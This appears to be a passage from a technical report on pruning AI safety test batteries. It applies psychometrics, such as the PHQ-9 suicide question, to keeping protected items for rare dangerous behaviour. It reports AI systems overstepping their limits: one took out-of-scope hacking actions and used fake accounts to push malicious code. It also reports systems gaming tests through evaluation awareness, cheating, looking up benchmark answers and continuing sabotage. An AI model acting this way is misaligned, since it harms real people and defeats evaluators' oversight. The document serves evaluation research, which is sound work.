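In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 had real internet access and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release systems. In nine of the 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts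 that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The same exercise could not have revealed this behaviour without real or simulated internet access.

Asking the system about such a situation would take much less work, but the answer may be misleading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. A system that failed the scenario would therefore have passed a question about harm. The paper also reports similar results for systems from other developers. The experiment shows that a battery can test for this behaviour without exposing anyone to it, since simulated targets were enough to elicit it.

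Long scenarios with tools are especially likely to be pruned because they cost the most to run. If no system in the cohort fails one, it provides zero bits of information, so a rule based on bits per dollar will drop it early.

Shortening a battery can remove cues without anyone noticing. Suppose that five of 500 items happen to contain a phrase that makes some future system misbehave. A random selection of 25 items would include at least one of the five only 23% of the time. Selecting by mutual information doesn't favour items for containing the phrase, because no system in the cohort reacts to it. Whether these items are kept depends entirely on what else they contain.

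Length of interaction may matter in the same way. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) argues that a system can do well on isolated prompts and still behave poorly in a long collaboration, where it might accumulate false assumptions or become more flattering as the user becomes more emotionally invested. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but a battery of single prompts can't include the long interactions it describes.

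### Systems that suspect a test

A system that recognises a test may answer as a member of a safer class would. If it does so on every item, no latent class model can separate it from that class. Suppose class $a$ is safe and class $b$ only behaves safely in tests, so that $\omega_{ja}=\omega_{jb}$ for every item $j$. Their combined contribution to the probability of a row of scores is then

$$(\pi_a+\pi_b)\prod_j\omega_{ja}^{x_j}(1-\omega_{ja})^{1-x_j}.$$

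This expression contains only the sum of the two shares, so the table would look the same whether all of these systems were safe or none were. Collecting more responses under the same conditions would not change that.

Systems now often consider whether they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some are weakening faster than expected. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Those details come from a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

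A system can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought, so Anthropic tries to measure the effect on the system's choices. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to review transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge then scores each transcript for whether awareness of a test shaped "a substantive choice". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the November 2026 system card that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier systems. Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in the system's safety, but cheema objects that the card gives little information about whether the awareness made behaviour look better or worse, or by how much, so nobody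 can use the 43% to correct the test results.

The peralice result gives a rough estimate of the effect's size in one environment. It is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying system with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Systems also seem to suspect a test most often on the items that matter most. An earlier system, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite. The rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. If systems behave better when they suspect a test, these scenarios will produce fewer failures than they otherwise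 would. Scores will then vary less between systems, so an information criterion will rank these scenarios lower.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a system look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six systems behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. The evaluations used long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six systems did worse in the evaluations. Stating that the agent was in an evaluation produced no significant change, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the systems that most often stated a wrong objective.

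This may partly explain why a single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line mentions a benchmark of "agent behaviour", which strongly hints at the objective. An item could also earn a high score because some systems guess what it is testing and others don't, which makes their responses differ even if they would behave identically in real use.

When AISI and Anthropic investigated the July incident, systems newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the systems' awareness that they were being evaluated. The formula shows why test scores alone cannot settle this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the system's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were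 simulated, so the same reasoning could lead it to attack real people.

### Short tests that developers can see

Spagliardi and colleagues consider fixed subsets suitable for shared leaderboards, but once the items are public, developers can train on them and systems can look them up. On the published benchmark BrowseComp, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers online and decrypt the evaluation data instead of solving the problems, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

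McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users. Several concern longevity, or how long the results stay trustworthy. One is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which the reviewers gave a risk of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that restricting evaluation on demand would make the problem 70% less likely, reducing the risk to 0.24. These numbers are expert judgements rather than measurements. The reviewers also acknowledged that secrecy has a drawback, because researchers make faster progress with benchmarks they can download.

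This evidence is about published benchmarks in general and doesn't compare a short form with its full battery. Whether shortening a test makes it easier to exploit depends on how a developer or a system exploits it.

A long battery resists leaks mainly when most of its items stay private. If 25 items leak and a developer trains on them, they determine the whole score of a 25-item test but at most half a percentage point of a 5,000-item score. If all 5,000 items are public, the longer test loses this advantage, because training on 5,000 prompts is not much harder than training on 25.

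Repeated runs are a clearer problem for short tests. Suppose a developer has 20 snapshots that each pass each item with probability 0.8, independently, and releases the one with the highest score. The best snapshot will score about 93% on average on 25 items by luck alone, but about 81% on 5,000 items. Real snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so the gain from luck would be smaller, but a short test would still exaggerate safety more than a long one, even if nobody trained on the items.

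Whether a system recognises a test probably depends less on the battery's length than on its fixed wording. Evaluators usually present each item in a separate conversation, so the system sees the same clues whether the battery has 25 items or 5,000. Fixed wording is a risk because copies of the items can enter the training data. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend generating new scenarios and varying them so that systems can't memorise a checklist. Varying the wording would make pruning harder, because response probabilities estimated for one version may not hold for the next.

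### Items that gain or lose value

An item's score can change as AI systems change. Hofmann and colleagues found that the most informative items shifted during training. Suppose 90% of cautious systems but only 10% of permissive ones refuse a certain request. If the two classes are equally common, the request provides 0.53 bits of information about a system's class, as before. Every system passes an oversight item, so that item provides none. A year later, developers have trained permissive systems so that 90% of them refuse the request too, but half of them now fail the oversight item. The request now provides zero bits and the oversight item provides 0.31.

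An evaluator who had kept the request and dropped the oversight item would see from the short battery's results that the request no longer separates the classes, but would have no data showing that the oversight item has become useful. Refitting the latent classes to new responses from the short battery wouldn't reveal this either. To find out, the evaluator has to run the dropped items on new systems.

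Such changes can be quick. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese systems went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American systems in a few months. They can also reverse. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 did not appear to share this tendency. Whether a sabotage item seems worth keeping could therefore depend on which recent Anthropic systems the cohort includes.

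### What pruning adds to the limits of a full battery

Keeping every item would not solve most of these problems. A full battery can't detect a behaviour if none of its items creates the conditions that trigger it, and a system that recognises tests may recognise every item. AISI acknowledges that its sabotage testing covered a limited number of scenarios and that it could not rule out effects of evaluation awareness. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the system's alignment without substantial further experiments. A full battery also goes out of date, and developers can train on it if it is public.

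Pruning also removes items that are useful only for cases not yet seen. If all 192 calibration systems passed an item, the full battery can still detect the first new system that fails it, but a shortened battery without that item can't. To notice the failure, the evaluator has to read the results item by item, because a single failure hardly changes the average.

A few items can greatly affect a benchmark's overall result. On a wider benchmark of cheating, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments, but peralice found two in which it cheated often enough to bring the overall average to about 10%. A shortened benchmark without those two would have recorded almost no cheating.

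Shortening the battery also loses the variety needed to notice odd patterns of responses. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told systems to be extra cautious, checking for unexpected passes and failures caught most of the selective changes. It caught only 35% of the systems that were cautious throughout, but comparing each system's ability on a 40-item test with its earlier ability caught 84% of them. A short test can therefore detect a general change if there is an earlier result to compare it with, but it may miss a selective one. The researchers add that they only prompted systems to change, and that their checks might not catch a system trained to evade them.

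A failure is unexpected only if the system was very likely to pass. For an item that the fitted IRT model gives a 95% chance of passing, a failure carries $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, of surprise, and a pass only 0.07. For an item with a 50% chance, either result carries exactly 1 bit, so neither is unexpected. An adaptive test based on Fisher information tends to favour these items, which are the least useful for detecting unexpected results.

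Pruning by mutual information does somewhat less damage, because an item passed by 90% of one class and 10% of another is fairly predictable once the class is known. But it removes items that every class nearly always passes, which are the best ones for spotting a system that belongs to no known class. Suppose a battery has 100 items that members of every class pass 99% of the time, so that each item has zero mutual information with the classes. If failures are independent, a member of any known class would fail five or more of these items only about 0.3% of the time, so a new system that failed that many would deserve a close look. Pruning would drop all 100 items and remove that warning.

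## Keeping items for rare behaviour and testing the shortened battery

Designers of psychological tests for people have long had to decide whether to keep a question that few people answer in a worrying way. A widely used depression questionnaire shows what they gain and lose by dropping such a question.

### The question about suicide

In the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), people report how often in the past two weeks they have had problems such as low mood or poor sleep. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. A shorter version, the PHQ-8, leaves out the ninth question, which is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself.

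Dropping the ninth item of the PHQ-9 makes little difference to detecting depression. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2019) combined 54 studies with 16,742 participants, 2,097 of whom had major depression. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.996. At the usual cutoff of 10, the percentage of participants with major depression who were detected was about 3 points lower with the PHQ-8, and the two versions were about equally good at recognising participants without it.

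The ninth question is nearly redundant for measuring depression, but it helps to predict suicide attempts. Among outpatients of one American health system, about 4% of those who answered "nearly every day" attempted suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those who answered "not at all". The answer still predicted attempts after researchers allowed for age, sex, past treatment and the other eight answers.

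It is also an imperfect detector. Wu and colleagues note that most people who report such thoughts are not suicidal. In the same health system, the 70% of patients who answered "not at all" every time accounted for 22% of the suicide attempts.

Some researchers leave the question out for practical reasons. *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care* explains that its survey omitted the question because not all the interviewers were trained mental health providers. The paper adds that leaving it out barely affects scores, because active thoughts of self-harm are uncommon.

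Statistical selection can also remove the suicide question. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation of a 3-Item Patient Health Questionnaire as a Shortened Survey*, fitted an IRT model to the answers of 27,933 American adults. For each length from one to eight questions, they chose the set with the most test information, which is based on Fisher information rather than mutual information. The suicide question ranked seventh of nine, so every form with six questions or fewer left it out. The six-question form still correlated at 0.98 with the full score.

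An earlier study used the same method on clinical samples and ranked the suicide question first. Perlis and colleagues think their ranking differed because suicidal thoughts are probably much less common in the general population than among patients. They designed their short form for population surveys and stress that clinicians still need to ask about suicide.

Clinicians call a question like this a critical item. They read the answer separately, whatever the total score, and find out more if it is worrying. A short form can reserve a place for such an item. For example, the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, has six items about problems, three about everyday functioning and one about risk, according to SORD's *CORE-10 BSL*.

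### Giving small classes more weight

Evaluators of AI systems could also change the score so that it favours rare-behaviour items. One way is to keep mutual information but treat all $K$ classes as equally large:

$$I_{\text{eq}}=h\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\omega_{jk}\right)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k h(\omega_{jk}).$$

In the invented population of 1,000 systems, weighting the three classes equally raises the perfect detector's score from 0.081 to 0.92 bits. The entropy ceiling on that score rises because the formula now treats the dangerous class as a third of the population. The score of the good everyday item, to which 80% of cautious, 20% of permissive and 50% of dangerous systems answer "yes", falls from 0.275 to 0.19 bits.

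The disadvantage of equal shares is that they give a third of the weight to noisy estimates from a tiny class. If a cohort of 192 contains five dangerous systems, and every system has an even chance of scoring 1 on an irrelevant item, all five will give the same response one time in 16. The item then scores about 0.25 bits, more than the good everyday item. Among 5,000 such items, about 310 would score this high by chance, and more would if the five systems were near copies of each other.

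A smaller adjustment may be enough. If the evaluator counts the dangerous class as 5% of the population instead of 33%, the perfect detector scores 0.29 bits and the good everyday item 0.26. The irrelevant item on which all five dangerous systems agree by chance scores only about 0.05.

Another option is to ignore class shares altogether. Bartolucci, d'Agostino and Montanari (2018), in *An investigation of the discriminant power and dimensionality of items*, used an index that takes an item's highest and lowest probabilities across the classes:

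$$M_j=\max_k\omega_{jk}-\min_k\omega_{jk},\qquad D_j=\frac{M_j}{\max_h M_h}.$$

The maximum in the second formula covers only items on the same topic as item $j$. The perfect detector has an $M_j$ of 1 and the good everyday item has an $M_j$ of 0.6, no matter how few systems are dangerous. The best item on each topic always has a $D_j$ of 1, so no cutoff can remove a whole topic.

They tried the index on 89 items about the health of 1,699 nursing-home residents, using six latent classes. A cutoff of 0.5 kept 63 items, including 18 of the 21 on mood and behavioural disorders. They considered this too conservative and switched to an index based on IRT discrimination, which kept 35 items, only four of them on mood and behaviour. For a safety battery, the first result may be better.

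Both indices depend on extreme estimates, which are often the least reliable. In the IRT version, one of the 15 incontinence items had an estimated discrimination of exactly 20, which looks like an upper limit set by the software, while the next highest was about 1. Dividing by 20 pushed the other 14 items far below the cutoff, including the direct questions about urinary and faecal incontinence. The index based on probabilities avoids that problem because a difference between probabilities can't exceed 1. However, it is unreliable when a class has only a few members. The smallest class in the nursing-home data had roughly 170 people, about 10% of the residents, but a dangerous class of AI systems might have five members.

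Neither equal shares nor the highest-minus-lowest index reflects how harmful a behaviour is, so the item that detects British spelling, which is harmless, still scores as high as the perfect detector.

### Counting the cost of mistakes

An evaluator can account for harm by scoring each item on how much it reduces the expected penalty for mistakes. For example, the evaluator might treat each system as cautious or permissive, or hold it back as dangerous. The penalty might be 1 for confusing a cautious system with a permissive one, 50 for holding back a safe system and 1,000 for missing a dangerous one.

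With no items, the cheapest policy is to treat every system as cautious. The average cost per system is

$$0.01\times1{,}000+0.495\times1=10.495.$$

The perfect detector removes the first term, which lowers the total by 10 per system. The good everyday item lowers only the second term, from 0.495 to 0.198, a reduction of about 0.3. The table compares the scores for several items.

| Item | Mutual information, true shares (bits) | Mutual information, equal shares (bits) | Highest minus lowest probability | Cost saved per system |
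|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good everyday item | 0.275 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Poor everyday item | 0.084 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Perfect detector | 0.081 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Detector with 2% false alarms | 0.053 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 9.0 |
| Detector that fires half the time | 0.035 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Perfect detector of a harmless class | 0.081 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the unusual 1% of systems are harmless, and misclassifying one counts as a loss of 1. Only the last column distinguishes the danger detector from the British spelling detector.

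People may disagree about how bad each error is, but the perfect detector reduces expected loss more than the good everyday item does if missing a dangerous system is at least 30 times as bad as confusing a cautious system with a permissive one.

Nobody knows the share of dangerous systems, which can matter more than the exact costs. If that share were 0.1% instead of 1%, the detector with 2% false alarms would save only 0.01 per system instead of 9. In every 1,000 systems, it would catch one dangerous system, saving 1,000, but it would also flag about 20 safe ones, and holding those back would cost about 1,000. If the evaluator could instead investigate each flagged system reliably for 5, the detector would save about 0.9 per system. An item's value therefore depends partly on what the evaluator does after a flag.

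Choosing items one at a time by how much each reduces expected loss can also miss useful combinations. If 0.1% of systems are dangerous, a detector that catches all of them but flags 5% of safe ones doesn't reduce expected loss by itself, because holding back every flagged system would cause a greater loss than missing the dangerous ones. Two such detectors with independent false alarms would reduce expected loss by about 0.9 per system if the evaluator held back only systems that both flagged. Greedy selection by expected loss would give each detector a value of zero and choose neither. The guarantee for greedy selection by mutual information doesn't carry over to expected loss.

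### A short battery beside a protected set

An item that every calibration system passes has the same estimated pass probability in every class, so its equal-share score, highest-minus-lowest index and estimated cost saving are all zero. Any reason to keep it has to come from outside the response table.

A practical solution is to divide the battery into two parts. A short battery, chosen by greedy selection, handles routine classification. A protected set contains the items for serious behaviours, and no information score can remove them. An evaluator could build the protected set as follows:

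1. Before looking at the response table, list the behaviours that would change a decision about releasing or using a system.
2. For each behaviour, list the conditions in which it might appear, such as a long task, access to certain tools or a note saying that nobody is monitoring the conversation.
3. Keep at least two scenarios for each important combination, written from different templates, and keep deliberately paired scenarios together.
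4. Run the set on every system and read each result separately instead of adding it to a total.

Several scenarios are necessary because a single scenario can easily miss the behaviour, as the suicide question does. If each scenario independently exposes a dangerous system half the time, two will catch 75% of such systems and four will catch 94%.

Adaptive tests must not be able to skip the protected set. Psychogyiopoulos, Smits and van der Ark (2025), in *A novel CAT method for QoL screening*, built an adaptive version of the PHQ-9 from a latent class model. It stops once it can predict with enough confidence whether a person's total score would reach a cutoff. At the cutoff of 10, one version needed only 1.8 questions on average, so many people would probably never reach the question about suicide. A clinician who wanted that answer would have to ask the question separately, and protected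 items in an adaptive AI battery would also have to be run separately.

More protected items also mean more false alarms. If a set has 40 items and each independently flags 2% of safe systems by mistake, a safe system has a 55% chance of at least one flag. The evaluator therefore needs time to read transcripts and rerun flagged scenarios, or people will soon learn to ignore the flags.

A protected list also tends to grow, because people can easily add an item after an incident but risk blame if they remove one and the behaviour later appears. After a few years, the list could cost as much to run as the original battery. A fixed budget helps, because anyone adding a scenario must then remove an old one or justify more spending. Good reasons to remove an item include broken tools, a leaked prompt, or a newer scenario that catches the same known failures under the same conditions, but a long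 run of passes is not enough by itself.

The evaluator should also keep running a few of the dropped items, since some may become informative as systems change. If new systems start failing 1% of the dropped items, a random draw of 50 has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Five different draws of 50 together have a 92% chance.

CORE System Trust's *CORE-10 information* recommends giving clients the full questionnaire at the start of treatment, the shorter CORE-10 at later sessions, and the full questionnaire again at the end if the last session is planned. An AI developer could similarly run the full battery on a new base system and before release, and the two-part battery on the snapshots in between.

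### Testing the shortened battery

A short battery can be bad even when the full battery it came from is good. In *On the sins of short-form development*, Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000) criticised researchers for being too optimistic that a short form keeps the validity of the full form. They argued for holding short forms to high standards, whereas some reviewers had opposed them.

Kleka and Soroko (2018), in *How to Avoid the Sins of Questionnaires Abridgement?*, list errors that Smith and colleagues identified. These include failing to test the short form on an independent sample, to check that it classifies people accurately, and to show that the time saved is worth the lost validity. Another is failing to compare the short and full forms using separate administrations. Running the short battery separately matters because if an evaluator extracts 25 columns from the full response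 table instead, every random error in those columns affects both scores and makes them agree more closely than they should.

Holding out individual systems is not enough, because a cohort may contain near copies. If it has six fine-tuned versions of one base system and the evaluator holds out two, the other four have already influenced the classes and the choice of items. For a stricter test, the evaluator removes every system from one developer, refits the classes, chooses the items again and tests them on the removed systems. The evaluator repeats this for each developer and reports the worst result as well as the average. Developer names don't always identify near copies, so holding out groups of systems with similar responses is also worthwhile.

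The results should show how many systems in each class the battery detected, because overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate. Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues fitted their test to 10,343 people and tried it on 10,342 others. A version that used 3.2 questions on average correctly classified 98.1% of people as having or not having at least mild symptoms, but it missed 6.9% of those who had them.

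The evaluator should also compare the short battery with many random subsets that cost the same to run and have the same mix of topics. Adding the same protected set to the short battery and to each random subset is fairest, because the comparison then measures only the value of how the routine items were chosen. If random items classify systems equally well, the evaluator may as well use them, since they are not tuned to one cohort.

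Ordinary cohorts contain too few dangerous systems to measure detection well. To calculate what a perfect record supports, let $s$ be the battery's sensitivity, the proportion of dangerous systems it detects. The chance of detecting $n$ independent dangerous systems without a miss is $s^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the lowest sensitivity compatible with that record at 95% confidence:

$$s=0.05^{1/n}.$$

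If a battery detects all five dangerous systems in a cohort, the result supports a sensitivity of at least 55%. Supporting at least 90% takes 29 detections without a miss, or 46 tests with one miss. Supporting at least 95% takes 59 detections without a miss, and at least 99% takes 299.

To get enough cases, an evaluator can train systems to have a known bad behaviour, such as switching off a logging tool when it slows a task down. These systems should differ in base system, training data and the conditions that trigger the behaviour. Twenty-nine copies of one base system trained on the same examples would be closer to one independent test than to 29. The evaluator should also run the full battery on the trained systems, to tell whether the shortened battery missed a behaviour because items were removed or because no item in the full battery could detect it.

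Known-positive systems can also help to choose items. Adding 29 of them to a cohort of 192 that has no dangerous members would raise a detector's maximum possible score from zero to 0.56 bits. This is another way to give the dangerous class more weight, since the evaluator decides how many to add. The shortened battery must be tested on different systems from those used to choose its items. Otherwise the test only shows that the items detect the behaviours they were selected to detect.

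Success on these systems doesn't guarantee success on naturally dangerous ones, which may behave differently and hide the behaviour if they suspect a test. It is more informative to train some systems on one form of the behaviour and others on a related form, then choose items using the first group and test those items on the second. For example, the first group might be trained to switch off the logging tool and the second to delete the logs afterwards.

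The test should also include safe systems. If the battery flags none of 29 safe systems, the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing that the rate is below 2% requires testing about 150 safe systems with none flagged.

### More runs of each protected item

The money saved by dropping redundant items can pay for repeated runs of the protected ones. If a system shows a behaviour with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives, for large $n$,

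$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate under the tested conditions is below about 3%, whereas a single pass shows only that it is below 95%.

If all items cost the same to run, an evaluator could replace one run of a 5,000-item battery with one run of 100 routine items and 100 runs of each of 49 protected items. If no protected item ever failed, the failure rate would be below about 3% for each item and below about 0.06% on average across all 49. But if each protected item cost 100 times as much as a routine one, the same budget would pay for only one run of each protected item.

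Many requests that seem uninformative in a table with one response per cell can still produce harmful responses when they are run repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open systems 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, it helped with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request at an ordinary setting, it helped at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

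Drawing 10,000 responses per item is expensive, so they developed a cheaper method using importance sampling. They alter the system's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often, then sample from that version and correct for the change. If $q$ is the probability of a response $x_i$ in the unsafe version and $p$ its probability in the original, the estimated rate from $k$ responses is

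$$\hat r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. As a simple example, the original might give harmful responses once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version in half of its runs, with each harmful response 5,000 times as likely as before. In 500 runs, the unsafe version would give about 250 harmful responses. Each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is $250/5{,}000/500$, or one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary runs, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response at all.

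Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The method requires access to the system's internals, which outside evaluators of closed systems rarely have. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the rate for another, so some of the extra runs should go to rewordings.

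In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only prompts and responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generates similar prompts and repeats. The probability of the target behaviour is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If each stage kept the most extreme tenth, four stages would reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. They tried the method on ten open systems and two leading closed ones, and it produced estimates from as few as 200 runs.

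Eshra and colleagues tested the search on excessively long and repetitive responses, which are easy to grade by degree. But a system either switches off a logging tool or leaves it on, so the search has no intermediate steps to follow. The results also apply only to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

Another approach is to forecast how behaviours too rare to stand out in an evaluation could matter once a system handles a very large number of queries, as Jones and other researchers at Anthropic did in 2025. Angell and colleagues consider that work limited because it relies on hand-crafted proxies for the risk of each query. Forecasting is still worth trying, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses would appear about once a day in a system that answers a million queries daily.

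Kim and colleagues' method looks for the versions of a problem that cause most failures. It suits yes-or-no outcomes and closed systems, but how many runs it saves depends on how systematic the failures are. For one system and problem, it reduced the number of runs by a factor of 16 when a failure meant a wrong majority among 16 attempts, but by less than 4 when it meant a wrong majority among four. It might help even less for a safety evaluator who cares about a single bad action. The method also has to observe some failures before it can learn where they occur, so if a protected scenario produces none, the evaluator has to rely on the $3/n$ rule.
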